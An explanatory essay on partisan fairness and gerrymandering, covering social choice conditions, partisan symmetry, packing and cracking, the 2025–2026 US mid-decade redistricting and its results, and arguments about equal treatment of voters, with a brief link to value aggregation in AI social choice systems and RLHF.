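# Partisan fairness, gerrymandering and the aggregation of values

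## What does partisan fairness ask of a voting system?

Partisan fairness is the principle that a method for combining many people's values into one result should not systematically favour any particular set of values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, states it in this general form and identifies its violation as gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a political party. Political scientists and judges have mostly applied partisan fairness to parties and seats, but the principle covers any value group, meaning any group of people who share a set of values. A party's voters are the best-documented example of a value group.

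A voting system is unfair in the partisan sense when it systematically favours one set of values, so that the advantage stays with those values even when the number of people who hold them changes. Majority rule disappoints the smaller group and in a sense favours the larger one, but only because of its size, and it would favour the other group just as much if the numbers were reversed.

### Votes, seats and districts

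In a single-member district, voters elect one representative, and the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. The United States Congress first required such districts for federal elections in 1842. A party's vote share, V, is the fraction of all votes it receives, and its seat share, S, is the fraction of seats it wins. The examples below have only two parties, so one party's shares determine the other's.

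Districting is a form of grouping. The system divides people into parts, summarises each part (here by a single winner) and combines the summaries. Pooling combines everyone's votes at once, as a national popular vote for president would. The two results can disagree because grouping discards the margin of victory in each district. A district counts as one seat whether a party carries it by 51% to 49% or by 90% to 10%. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, in which Al Gore and Hillary Clinton received more votes than their opponents but lost in the electoral college, which counts mostly by state.

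Unlike state borders, legislative districts have to be redrawn, because American law requires them to have equal populations and people move. A state can be divided into equal districts in very many ways, and, as Eguia (2022) points out in *A Measure of Partisan Advantage in Redistricting*, different maps yield different seat outcomes. Whoever draws the lines therefore has some power over the result.

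### Anonymity and neutrality

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, has two conditions that make "treating everyone alike" precise. Suppose Ann and Ben vote for option x and Cal votes for option y, so x wins by majority rule. If Ann and Cal exchange ballots, x still has two votes and still wins. A rule is *anonymous* if exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result. If all three voters instead switch sides from their original votes, y has two votes and wins. A rule is *neutral* if swapping the options on every ballot always swaps them in the result.

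A rule can be neutral or anonymous without being both. If Ann alone decides, the rule is neutral, because the result switches whenever her vote does, but it isn't anonymous, because swapping her vote with Cal's can change the winner. If x wins unless all three people vote for y, the rule is anonymous but not neutral, because y needs three votes and x needs only one. The second rule is a simple example of an aggregation method that favours one set of values.

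Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, describes the framework for the best-known result that uses these conditions. Each person votes 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference, and simple majority picks the option with more supporters, or declares a tie. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for two options simple majority is the only rule that always gives a definite result (a tie included), is anonymous and neutral, and ensures that if an option is winning or tied and any one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

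Electing a legislature by districts is not the same as simple majority rule, so it must break at least one of these conditions. It breaks anonymity, because the result depends on where each ballot is cast as well as on which party it supports. Suppose nine voters are divided into three districts of three. Party A wins the first two districts by two votes to one and gets no votes in the third, so it has four of the nine votes and two of the three seats. If an A voter in the first district exchanges ballots with a B voter in the third, Party A still has four votes but only one seat. The system is still neutral, because every district changes hands if all nine voters switch parties.

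This also shows that neutrality in May's sense is too weak a test for a map. Switching every ballot puts B's supporters exactly where A's supporters were, so B gets the advantage that the district lines gave A. A better comparison changes where each party's supporters are as little as possible. If we return to the original ballots and switch one B voter to A, B has the same four votes that A had when it won two seats, but B wins only one seat, whichever B voter we switch.

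### Symmetry, proportionality and neutral line-drawing

Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies*, build their standard on that better comparison. They begin with one district, where v is the Democratic vote share and s(v) is 1 if the Democrat wins and 0 otherwise. The ordinary plurality rule satisfies s(v) = 1 − s(1 − v). They liken this to May's neutrality, because swapping the party labels changes only who holds the seat. Ballot-stuffing can violate the equation. If it raises the Democratic share by ten percentage points, a Democrat with 45% of the real vote wins, while a Republican with 45% loses.

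For a whole legislature the condition has the same shape. Write S(V) for the seat share that a party can expect under a given map when its vote share is V. The map meets the standard of *partisan symmetry* if

S(V) = 1 − S(1 − V), for every V.

The left side is the first party's seat share when it has a share V of the votes. The right side is the second party's seat share when it has the same share of the votes, since the first party then has 1 − V and the second takes the remaining seats. The legislature can fail this equation even when every district satisfies its own, as the example with nine voters showed.

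Partisan symmetry has unusually strong support among specialists. In *The Future of Partisan Symmetry as a Judicial Test for Partisan Gerrymandering*, Grofman and King (2007) called it virtually a consensus view of fairness in American plurality elections, though both had spent years developing and defending it.

*Proportionality* is a more demanding standard, which requires a party's seat share to equal its vote share (S = V). Suppose a party wins 52% of the votes and 60% of the seats. That result is enough to establish that proportionality fails, by eight points. Judging symmetry also requires knowing what seat share the *other* party would get with 52% of the votes. If it would also get 60%, the map treats the parties equally at that vote share and gives a bonus to whichever wins more votes. If it would get 45%, the map favours the first party.

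Proportional systems are therefore only one kind of symmetric system. Katz and colleagues give the example of a party that wins 75% of the seats with 55% of the votes, which is fair by the symmetry standard if its rival would also win 75% of the seats with 55% of the votes. Even a system that gives the majority party every seat can be symmetric. People who object to such a system are objecting to how much seat shares change when vote shares do, which the symmetry standard doesn't restrict. American state constitutions also differ on how large that change should be, with some requiring districts in which a small shift in opinion moves many seats and others encouraging districts that protect incumbents.

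It is usually hard to know how many seats the other party would have won with the same share of the vote, because the parties rarely swap vote shares from one election to the next. Wisconsin's lower house elections came close to providing this comparison. By Katz and colleagues' approximate figures, Republicans averaged 48% of the vote across districts in 2012 and won 60% of the seats. In 2014, under the same map, Democrats averaged 48% and won 36%. Two elections with different candidates give only an estimate of a map's average effect, but the 24-point gap is probably too large to be explained by the candidates alone.

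Where no such pair of elections exists, an analyst has to model the reversed result, which some judges have been reluctant to accept. Grofman and King report that when the Supreme Court considered a Texas map in 2006, Justice Kennedy was reluctant to strike it down over "unfair results that would occur in a hypothetical state of affairs". The objection has some force, but any comparison between parties with unequal support has to assume something. Even the raw figures of 52% and 60% suggest bias only if we assume that seats should match votes.

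The remaining standard concerns how the lines were drawn. Eguia calls it neutrality, but *neutral line-drawing* is a safer name because May's condition is also called neutrality. A map meets the standard if each party wins the number of seats one would expect from lines drawn without regard to party and only for traditional reasons, such as equal population, compactness and respect for county and town boundaries.

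Eguia shows with a small example that neutral line-drawing and symmetry can conflict. A state consists of three islands with equal populations and elects three legislators. Party A has 90% of the vote on one island and 30% on each of the other two, and Party B has the rest, so each party has half of the statewide vote. The obvious districts, one per island, give A one seat and B two, even though no one drew the lines to favor B. Symmetry requires that two parties with equal votes can expect equal seats, which here would mean drawing districts across the water to benefit A. Eguia asks whether doing so would be a correction or a gerrymander. He sees a strong case for symmetry but bases his own measure on neutral line-drawing, largely because the Supreme Court's majority has refused to equate fairness with symmetry and has treated asymmetries of this kind as natural.

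Katz and colleagues disagree, arguing that keeping party data away from the people who draw the lines removes the intent to harm but not the possibility of harm, since a blind process can by chance produce the same map a gerrymanderer would have chosen. They are right about that, but a defender of neutral line-drawing can reply that the asymmetry on the islands came from where voters chose to live, and that it is odd to blame a map for it. The two sides disagree about whether fairness is a property of outcomes or of procedures, which election data cannot settle. State constitutions also differ. By Eguia's account, Missouri's adopts symmetry, Florida's forbids districts drawn with intent to favour a party, and Michigan's requires map-makers to use "accepted measures of partisan fairness" without naming one.

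Baum's one-sentence principle does not determine which of the three to use. Symmetry is probably the closest fit, since it only rules out a standing advantage for one side. But a reader who takes "favouring" to mean something a designer does on purpose will find neutral line-drawing closer.

### From parties to AI systems

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, writes about a different kind of voting system, the AI social choice system. Much writing on the ethics of artificial intelligence proposes that an AI system should act on the combined values of society, so that its designers need not impose their own. In the 2020 paper, Baum argues that designers would still have ethical work to do, because society has no single set of combined values. The values such a system arrives at depend on three decisions.

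*Standing* is the question of whose values count. Baum's running example is a self-driving car that must trade speed against energy use. If it learns only from its passengers, everyone else affected by the pollution has no standing. *Measurement* is how the system learns what the people with standing value. A questionnaire and a sensor that records driving will give different results for an environmentalist who drives fast, and either result could be taken as her true view. *Aggregation* is how the system combines the measured values into one set to guide its actions.

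Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI system or to a vote without making the process circular, because a vote on who may vote needs a list of voters. Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Grouping belongs to aggregation because it can change the result while standing and measurement stay fixed. Suppose the car's maker surveys every resident of a country about speed and energy. The maker could pool the answers and follow the majority, or it could find the majority answer in each city and follow whichever answer prevails in most cities. Both methods count the same people and the same answers, but the cars may behave differently. The 2024 paper accordingly lists gerrymandering as a way of manipulating aggregation, loaded questions as a way of manipulating measurement, and excluding everyone but one's allies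 as a way of manipulating standing. In real elections, district lines also affect what the ballots measure, because redistricting helps to create uncontested races, in which, Katz and colleagues observe, many people don't bother to vote.

Baum wrote in 2024 that actual AI social choice systems were uncommon and served mainly for research, but that depends on what counts as one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) described reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that the leading AI companies already relied on. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model that scores answers, and they then train the language model to score well. When the people disagree, fitting one reward model to all their judgements already aggregates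 them, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues consider opaque or flawed. Their questions for developers (which people give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it) are close to Baum's three.

The principle of partisan fairness came to AI ethics from election law. In 2020, Baum mentioned gerrymandering when he discussed the grouping of people, but he took the general problem from geography, where researchers had long known that different boundaries on a map yield different statistics. The 2024 paper refers to the principle by name and cites *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap*, a 2015 law review article by Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee that proposed a measure of gerrymandering based on the votes each party wastes.

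## How can district lines change who wins when no vote changes?

Each district counts as one seat whatever the margin, so votes for the loser and the winner's votes beyond a bare majority don't add seats. District lines determine how many of each party's votes fall into these two groups, so moving the lines can change which party controls a legislature even if no one changes their vote.

### Packing and cracking

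Suppose a state has 500 voters in five districts of 100. Party A has 260 supporters (52%) and Party B has 240. The table gives the number of A voters in each district under two possible maps, and B voters make up the rest.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | A's total votes | A's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 85 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 42 | 260 | 1 |
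| Map 2 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 47 | 45 | 260 | 3 |

On Map 1, party A gets more votes than B but wins only one seat in five. District 1 shows *packing*, which means concentrating a party's voters in a few districts that it wins by wide margins. A has 85 votes there and needs 51, so the other 34 make no difference. The other four districts show *cracking*, which means spreading the rest of the party's voters over districts that it loses narrowly. A has 175 votes across those four districts and loses each by between 10 and 16 votes. This cracking is possible only because of the packing. If the 34 surplus A voters swapped places with 34 B voters from the other four districts, A would have 209 of the 400 votes in those districts, enough to win all four.

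Map 2 differs from Map 1 by swapping 27 A voters in District 1 with 27 B voters from the other districts. A smaller swap would be enough to give A a majority of seats. If new lines swap six A voters in District 1 with six B voters in District 2, and another six with six B voters in District 3, A has 51 votes in each of those two districts and wins both. Control of the legislature changes, although only 24 of the 500 people are in a different district and nobody votes differently.

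### How far can the lines shift the result?

Map 1 is the worst possible map for A, even if the map-maker could ignore geography and put any voter in any district. A party needs more than half of a district's votes to win its seat, so a party with less than half of all the votes can win a share of seats at most twice its share of votes. With 30% of the vote, it could win almost 60% of the seats if its voters formed bare majorities in those districts and lived nowhere else. In the example, B needs 51 votes for each seat, so its 240 votes are enough for the four seats it wins on Map 1 but not for five, which would take 255. A has a majority of the votes and could win all five seats with 52 votes in each. A's 260 votes can therefore produce any number of seats from one to five, depending only on the lines.

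The smallest vote share that can win a majority of seats follows from the same reasoning. With n districts of m voters each (both odd numbers), a party needs (n + 1)/2 districts and (m + 1)/2 votes in each of them. As a share of all nm votes, that is

¼ × (1 + 1/n) × (1 + 1/m).

With two parties and equal turnout in every district, the smallest vote share that can win a majority of seats approaches one quarter, or half the votes in half the districts, as the numbers of districts and voters grow. Under these conditions, a party could win 218 of the 435 seats in the United States House of Representatives with about 25.1% of the national vote.

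Real map-makers can't get close to these limits. They have to draw connected districts of equal population and take voters in whole neighbourhoods. They also don't know how people will vote, which matters a great deal.

### More seats or safer seats

A party draws its map before the election, mostly from past results, and may have to live with it for several elections. Suppose A controls the lines in the five-district state. It can put 52 of its voters in every district and expect to win all five seats, but if three A voters in each district change sides, it loses all five. Or it can fill one district entirely with B voters and have 65 of its own in each of the other four. It would then win those four seats even if 14 A voters in each changed sides. A party that wants more seats has to accept thinner margins and more risk.

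The better map depends on whether A wants more seats on average or a secure majority. Suppose A has a bad year with probability p, losing between 3 and 14 voters in every district it contests, and that in all other years nobody changes sides. A then wins 5 × (1 − p) seats on average with the five-seat map and always wins four with the four-seat map, so the five-seat map has the higher average only if p is below 20%. But if A mainly wants a majority, it should choose the four-seat map however small p is, because it will always win at least the three seats it needs.

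Guillermo Owen and Bernard Grofman (1988) studied both goals in *Optimal Partisan Gerrymandering*. In their model, the best plan is a form of packing and cracking in which the party packs its opponents into districts it gives up and spreads its own supporters evenly over the districts it means to win. Spreading them evenly helps because moving a supporter from a very safe district to a close one usually raises the chance of winning the close one more than it lowers the chance of winning the safe one. A party that is less sure of its vote should give up more districts.

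In *Optimal Gerrymandering: Sometimes Pack, but Never Crack* (2008), John Friedman and Richard Holden reached a different answer. They objected that the usual advice comes from models with only two types of voter, or with no uncertainty about how people will vote. In their model, voters range from committed supporters to committed opponents, and the map-maker has imperfect information about where each voter stands.

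Suppose one district has 40 B voters and 60 A voters, 20 of them lukewarm, and another has 52 committed A voters and 48 committed B voters. The first looks much safer for A in a normal year, but in a bad year the lukewarm voters switch to B and A loses it by 60 votes to 40, while still winning the second by 52 to 48. Friedman and Holden conclude that a party with good enough information should combine its fiercest opponents with a slightly larger number of its most committed supporters. It should then build the next district from the next most committed voters on each side, and so on. The fiercest opponents then become losing minorities in districts the party wins, whereas Owen and Grofman would pack them into districts it loses.

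Which plan is better depends largely on how well the party knows its voters. A party that relies on 52 committed supporters to hold a district will lose it if it has misjudged a few of them. Both models also let the map-maker move voters freely, but committed supporters and opponents often live far apart, which makes Friedman and Holden's districts hard to draw. Their point about lukewarm voters still applies to ordinary maps. A party can't tell from the size of a past majority how much of it will survive a bad year.

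Political writers call a gerrymander a *dummymander* when the party that drew it loses seats as a result. The definition doesn't specify what to compare the result with, and this became the main point of dispute after the 2026 American elections.

### The redistricting of 2025 and 2026

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to do it early, to help the party keep its narrow House majority in the November 2026 midterms. Texas adopted a map that could give Republicans five more seats. California's voters responded by approving Proposition 50, which replaced an independent commission's districts with ones the Democratic legislature had drawn to gain five seats. If both maps worked as planned, the two gains would cancel out, according to WTOP News' *What’s next in the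 national redistricting fight* (2025).

Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio also adopted new maps in 2025. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama had new maps in place by June 2026, after a Supreme Court ruling that weakened the Voting Rights Act. That month, WTOP News estimated that Republicans could gain 16 seats across eight states and Democrats could gain six in California and Utah. Court rulings and then a vote against Missouri's map kept it from taking effect, which reduced the possible Republican gains to 15 seats.

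The Downballot, a publication that covers American elections, measured the combined effect by adding up the 2024 presidential votes within the new districts. Trump carried 230 of the 435 districts on the old lines and would have carried 234 on the new ones. The increase is smaller than the projected gains partly because some of the Democrats Republicans targeted already represented districts Trump had won. In the median district, ranked by Trump's margin, his lead grew from 3.1 points to 4.5, compared with 1.5 points in the country as a whole.

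Under the new maps, Democrats had to do nearly five points better than in 2024 to win a majority, compared with 3.1 points under the old maps, according to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026). Strength In Numbers' *Democrats now have to win the House vote by 4 points* (2026) expressed the same obstacle as a national margin of four points. A four-point handicap would have decided many recent elections, but it was small compared with the swing in November.

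The new districts didn't look especially risky on paper. Trump would have won more than 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts Republicans targeted, according to an Associated Press estimate in Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*. Justin Levitt, a law professor who studies redistricting, told the AP that such a district is relatively safe in normal times.

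Texas was the clearest exception, because its plan relied on Latino voters who had only recently moved towards the Republicans. A year before the election, Jewish Insider's *Redistricting won’t help Republicans as they once expected* (2025) warned that two of the redrawn seats on the Mexican border had a long Democratic tradition, and that Democrats could keep both if they regained support among Hispanic voters. In Friedman and Holden's terms, the map-makers had relied on lukewarm supporters for these majorities.

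### The election of November 2026

On 11 November, with many western ballots still to count, Democrats led the national House vote by 13.4 points, which Strength In Numbers called the best midterm margin for either party since 1974. By 20 November they had won at least 257 seats, Rakich (2026) reported in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* for the election news site Votebeat. That was their highest total since 2008, and a few recounts and runoffs were still to come.

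*Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim, 2026) covers each redrawn seat, and CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* gives state totals. The table combines their figures with later reports. Its last two columns give Republican seats first and Democratic seats second.

| State | Party the map favoured | Seats targeted | Targets won | Seats before | Seats after |
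|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican | 5 | 1 | 25–13 | 24–14 |
| Florida | Republican | 4 | 0 | 20–8 | 20–8 (expected) |
| Ohio | Republican | 2 | 0 | 10–5 | 7–8 (expected) |
| North Carolina | Republican | 1 | 0 | 10–4 | 3–11 (before recounts) |
| Tennessee | Republican | 1 | 1 | 8–1 | 8–1 (expected) |
| Alabama | Republican | 1 | 0 | 5–2 | 5–2 |
| Louisiana | Republican | 1 | runoff pending | 4–2 | runoff pending |
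| California | Democratic | 5 | 5 | 9–43 | 4–48 (expected) |

Republicans redrew district lines to take 15 seats from Democrats, but Democrats kept 12 of them. Republicans won Texas's 32nd District and Tennessee's 9th, and NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026) reported that the party was favoured in the Louisiana runoff. Hunt's *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida* reports that Republicans won the Tennessee seat by only about 2,500 votes, in a district that Trump would have carried by 21 points in 2024.

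The bet on Latino voters failed. Henry Cuellar, a Democrat from the border city of Laredo, won by 36 points in a district that Trump would have carried by 10, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *So how did the Republicans' redistricting effort go?*. In Houston, Democrats won the new 9th District by 15 points, although Trump had carried it by 20 and a national Republican strategist had thought it safe. Adam Kincaid, who drew the map, said he had always maintained that it would work "if existing trends continued". Those trends didn't continue, but the rest of the Texas map held, and Democrats won only 14 of the state's 38 House seats with about 53% of the vote.

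### Did the maps backfire?

Besides NPR's, the confident early headlines included Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026) and Shorman's *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*. These reports mostly compared the results with the seats Republicans had hoped to gain. CBS News instead compared each state's new delegation with its old one. It called Texas a dummymander because Republicans had lost ground there. It also called Alabama one, although the party numbers there hadn't changed.

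Neither comparison separates the effect of the lines from the effect of the votes. Republicans also lost seats in Indiana, Missouri and Virginia, which used their old maps. To measure a new map's effect, we have to ask who would have won if people had cast the same 2026 votes in the old districts. Before election day, Kosuke Imai, a Harvard professor of government and statistics, told Cameron that he expected Republicans to lose seats but thought they would do even worse without the redistricting.

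Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, roughly estimated who would have won under the old district lines in several states. For each state, he calculated the difference between the House margin and Trump's 2024 margin in each new district and took the median as the state's swing. He then applied that swing to Trump's 2024 margin in each old district and counted the winners.

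In North Carolina, the swing of about 17.4 points would have given Democrats 10 of the 14 seats even on the old map, so most of the Republicans who lost there would have lost without the redistricting. When Trende wrote, Democrats also appeared to have won 10 seats on the new map, and he saw no harm from the change. Democrats later moved ahead in an eleventh seat, and by his method the new map then left Republicans with one fewer seat than the old map would have.

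That seat was probably the 3rd District, which had been safe for Republicans. To unseat the Democrat in the neighbouring 1st, they had moved thousands of Republican voters there from the 3rd and moved Democratic-leaning areas into the 3rd. The Democrat held the 1st with just over half of the vote, and the Republican in the 3rd lost by fewer than 300 votes. RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026) argues against the talk of dummymanders but accepts that this exchange of voters may have been a real one. It also argues that the Republican in the 3rd would probably have won even on the new lines in a less extreme year.

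In Texas, by contrast, the new map appeared to lose Republicans a seat but may have saved them one. Trende thinks Democrats would have held all five targeted seats on the old map, including the 32nd, which they lost on the new one. He also thinks Republicans would probably have lost the 15th and 23rd on either map, since the new lines hadn't weakened them there. That implies 15 Democratic seats on the old map and 14 on the new one. He suggests that two Florida Republicans might also have lost without the Republican voters that new lines added to their districts.

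The same test makes California's map look less successful. Democrats gained five seats there, but Trende estimates that the swing would have left Republicans with only four or five seats on the commission's map too. Proposition 50 may therefore have won Democrats at most one extra seat.

Ohio is harder to judge. Hunt counts it with North Carolina as an apparent dummymander, because its map was meant to give Republicans two-thirds of the seats and gave them less than half. But Hunt is comparing the outcome with the map's purpose, which doesn't show what the old districts would have produced. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that the Republican redistricting effort seemed to have backfired only in North Carolina, and "only barely". A week later, Rakich estimated that Republicans had won several more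 House seats than they would have on the 2024 maps, and called North Carolina "maybe a dummymander".

These later verdicts are more convincing than the early ones because they keep the votes fixed and change only the lines. Their main weakness is that new lines can also change how people vote. In Texas's 15th District, about three in five voting-age residents were new to the Republican incumbent. The Associated Press reported that this made it harder for her to win. If she would have won with her old voters, the old and new Texas maps would have given Democrats the same 14 seats.

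The redistricting may also have motivated its opponents to vote. Mother Jones' *The GOP’s mid-decade gerrymandering strategy was an epic fail* (2026) reports that turnout in majority-Black Montgomery County, Alabama, rose from 36% in 2022 to 50% in 2026, and attributes a surge in Black turnout across the South to anger at the Voting Rights Act ruling. If the new maps caused part of that anger, Democrats would have received fewer votes under the old maps, so applying the 2026 votes to the old maps makes them look worse for Republicans than they would have been. Nobody has a reliable figure for this effect, but it would have to be fairly large to cancel a gain of several seats.

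Trende also grants that Republicans might have done better with a more cautious new map, such as a safer version of North Carolina's old one. By that standard, some of these maps could be mistakes even if they worked better for Republicans than the ones they replaced.

One election doesn't settle whether a gamble was sensible, either. In a passage that RedState quotes, Rakich took five points off the Democratic margin in every race, which would still have left Democrats about nine points ahead nationally. Republicans would then have won 10 of North Carolina's 14 seats instead of three. A five-point change in the margin requires only 2.5% of voters to switch sides, so on this map that few voters can decide half of the delegation. Republicans face the same danger in Texas, where seven of them won by less than five points.

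The clearest example of a dummymander, a gerrymander that loses seats for the party it was meant to help, is a map that Indiana's Senate rejected before the election. The map was meant to win Republicans all nine of the state's congressional seats by dividing Indianapolis's Democrats among the surrounding Republican districts. Mohanty's *'Dodged a bullet'* describes how Purdue University's student newspaper later regrouped the precinct results by the rejected lines, dividing a precinct's votes by area where a line cut through it. Republicans would have won at most two seats and perhaps none. They won six on the existing map, which left Democrats two districts of their own.

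Wisconsin used newer state Assembly districts in the same 2026 election, and Democrats won 53 of the 99 seats. Truthout's *Wisconsin’s Former GOP Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic “Blue Wave”* reports that Republicans would have kept a 61 to 38 majority under the former Republican-drawn map. That estimate comes from the Election Law Clinic at Harvard Law School and Law Forward, a Wisconsin legal group, which applied the same partisan vote to the old districts. Both groups were arguing for reform, and their model can't show how different candidates would have fared. Still, the contrast with Indiana fits Owen and Grofman's advice. Indiana's plan conceded no district and spread Republican voters across all nine, while Wisconsin's old map conceded more than a third of the seats and had Republican margins in the rest wide enough to withstand a Democratic win of about eight points in the race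 for governor.

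## Why should aggregation not favour one set of values?

Many people would call a map like Wisconsin's old one unfair, but it is less clear who has grounds to complain, because every voter has one ballot, the districts have equal populations, and each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes. One answer is that individual voters do, because the effect of their ballots depends on where they live.

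### Equal treatment of voters

District elections aren't anonymous, as the earlier example of nine voters in three districts showed. In *Proportional Representation Within the Limits of Liberalism Alone* (2009), Eliora van der Hout and Anthony McGann point out that districts violate anonymity even when all are the same size. The Supreme Court's 1960s rule that districts must have equal populations therefore removes only one kind of inequality between voters.

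An anonymous and neutral rule has no partisan bias, in the sense that it must give equal seats to parties with equal votes. Suppose such a rule gives party A more seats than party B when they have equal votes. Pair each A voter with a B voter and let each pair exchange ballots. By anonymity, A still wins more seats. Now swap the two parties' names on every ballot. By neutrality, B wins more seats. But every voter now has their original ballot, and A won more seats with those ballots, which is a contradiction.

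So a neutral rule that gives one of two equally popular parties more seats can't be anonymous. An election law that never mentions a party can favour one only by making some people's ballots count differently from others'. But a rule can fail to be anonymous without favouring a party, because districts break anonymity even on a map that gives both parties equal chances.

A defender of districts can reply that anonymity is too strict a test of equal treatment. Suppose each of the nine voters is equally likely to choose either party. A voter decides her district when the other two voters in it split, and her district decides the legislature when the other two districts split. Each of these splits has a probability of one half, so every voter has a one in four chance of deciding which party wins, and by this measure the system treats all nine alike.

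That calculation assumes we know nothing about how anyone votes, but map-makers know a good deal. Bloks (2025), in *Why Geographic Electoral Districts Undermine Democratic Equality*, argues for measuring voting power with evidence about how votes are actually distributed. By that measure, people have less power if their group is spread inefficiently across the districts. Geography alone can cause this, so she concludes that no geographic map can treat all groups of equal size equally, and proposes assigning voters to districts at random. If we assigned the nine voters at random, a party with four votes would win two of the three seats about 21% of the time, whichever party it was. But representatives would no longer speak for a place, and local representation is a large part of the case for having districts.

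### Majority rule

Another argument against biased maps is that a party with more votes than its rival should be able to win more seats. McGann, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *A Discernable and Manageable Standard for Partisan Gerrymandering*, derive this principle from equal treatment, using a result that van der Hout and McGann published in 2009. They add to anonymity and neutrality the condition that a party never loses seats by gaining votes when nothing else changes.

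If 20 A voters stay at home in the state with 260 A voters and 240 B voters, the parties are tied and must receive equal numbers of seats (the proof ignores the problem of dividing an odd number of seats). When the 20 come back, A can't lose seats, so it must have at least as many as B. With two parties, a minority of voters can therefore never win a majority of the seats.

McGann and colleagues also argue that majority rule for the whole country implies partisan symmetry in each state. Suppose two states of equal size have ten seats each, and in each state A would win six seats with 60% of the vote, while B would win nine with the same share. The party with more votes in a state then wins more of its seats. But if A gets 60% in one state and B gets 60% in the other, the parties tie nationally and B wins 13 of the 20 seats. A few more votes would give A a national majority and might still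 leave it with only seven seats.

This example works because both maps favour B. If the second map favoured A by the same amount, each party would win ten seats. The Texas and California maps of 2025 were supposed to offset each other in a similar way. National majority rule is therefore a good reason to object to bias in the House as a whole, but a weaker reason to object to any single state's map.

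The proof also applies to more than gerrymanders, because it assumes anonymity across the whole electorate, which ordinary district elections don't satisfy. A court that took it literally would have to abolish districts. McGann and colleagues use it more modestly, as a reason to measure how far a map departs from symmetry. That seems sensible, but the proof doesn't establish how large a departure a court should tolerate.

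A defender of districts would reject the premise that voters are entitled to equality in the election of the whole legislature. On this view, a voter helps to choose one representative, and the system treats her equally if her ballot counts as much as any other in her district. District elections meet this narrower standard, because the result never changes if two voters in a district swap ballots.

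McGann and colleagues reply with the case of a voter whose district is fair, while officials elsewhere use gerrymandering or fraud to win an artificial majority. She elects the representative she wants, but the artificial majority outvotes him on everything. It would be strange to say she has been treated equally, since the whole House makes the laws that bind her. This reply is persuasive for a legislature that divides along party lines, but less so for one where representatives spend most of their effort on local projects and on helping their own constituents.

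### Does equality require proportional representation?

Van der Hout and McGann went further in 2009, arguing that treating voters equally implies proportional representation, in which parties receive seats in proportion to their votes. Anonymity alone gives some support to such systems. In *A Critical Discussion of the Characteristic Properties of List PR and FPTP* (2007), van der Hout, Stecher and de Swart identify anonymity as one of the properties that separate Dutch elections from British ones. Dutch parties win seats according to their national totals, so where a voter lives makes no difference.

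But anonymity alone doesn't guarantee proportionality. With two parties, giving every seat to the more popular one would also be anonymous and neutral, and no party would lose seats by gaining votes. The 2009 argument therefore concerns elections with several parties, where governing usually takes a coalition. Van der Hout and McGann apply anonymity and neutrality to coalitions as well as single parties, and add the condition that extra votes break ties. They conclude that a coalition must win most of the seats exactly when its parties together have most of the votes, as happens under pure proportional representation.

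The weak point is the step from parties to coalitions. Suppose a rule awards seats in proportion to the *square* of each party's votes. If three parties have 45%, 30% and 25% of the vote, the largest gets about 57% of the seats, although most people voted for the other two. Yet the rule is anonymous and neutral, and extra votes always help a party. It fails only when applied to coalitions. The two smaller parties get a combined 43% of the seats if they run separately, but would get 60% if they merged and kept all their voters.

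We could require that a coalition's total seats not depend on how its votes are divided among its parties. With three or more parties, this requirement and anonymity single out the proportional rule without neutrality or responsiveness, if seats are divisible and a party without votes gets no seats. But the requirement is hard to present as part of treating individual voters equally, because it protects like-minded people from losing influence when they split their votes between two parties. That aim is reasonable, but it concerns groups, and van der Hout and McGann had set out to avoid claims about groups.

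Even real proportional systems meet the coalition standard only approximately, because seats come in whole numbers. Van der Hout and McGann report an example from the political scientist Iain McLean in which three parties that together win 50.01% of the votes receive 49 of 100 seats. A defender of districts can reject anonymity across the whole electorate or reject the extension to coalitions. If she rejects only the extension, she still has to accept majority rule between two parties, but not any particular size of bonus for the winner.

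### Why should the losers accept the result?

After an election, the government expects the people who lost to obey laws they opposed. A fair procedure gives them a reason to obey, because their side would have won if enough people had agreed with them, and it may win next time. A gerrymander weakens that reason, because the map-maker has tried to choose the winner in advance. Justice Elena Kagan made a similar complaint in a 2019 dissent, writing that gerrymanders had allowed politicians to "entrench themselves in office as against voters' preferences" (reprinted in part by the political blog Crooks and Liars, 2019).

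In *Political Equality* (1989), the philosopher Charles Beitz rejected the idea that political equality simply means equal power over outcomes. He argued that fair terms of participation are those no citizen could reasonably refuse, given everyone's interests in recognition as an equal, equitable treatment and informed public deliberation. Beitz didn't think this always requires proportional representation, since a district system may serve those interests well enough. But a map-maker who packs and cracks a party's voters would struggle to justify the lines to them, because the only reason for the lines is to make them lose.

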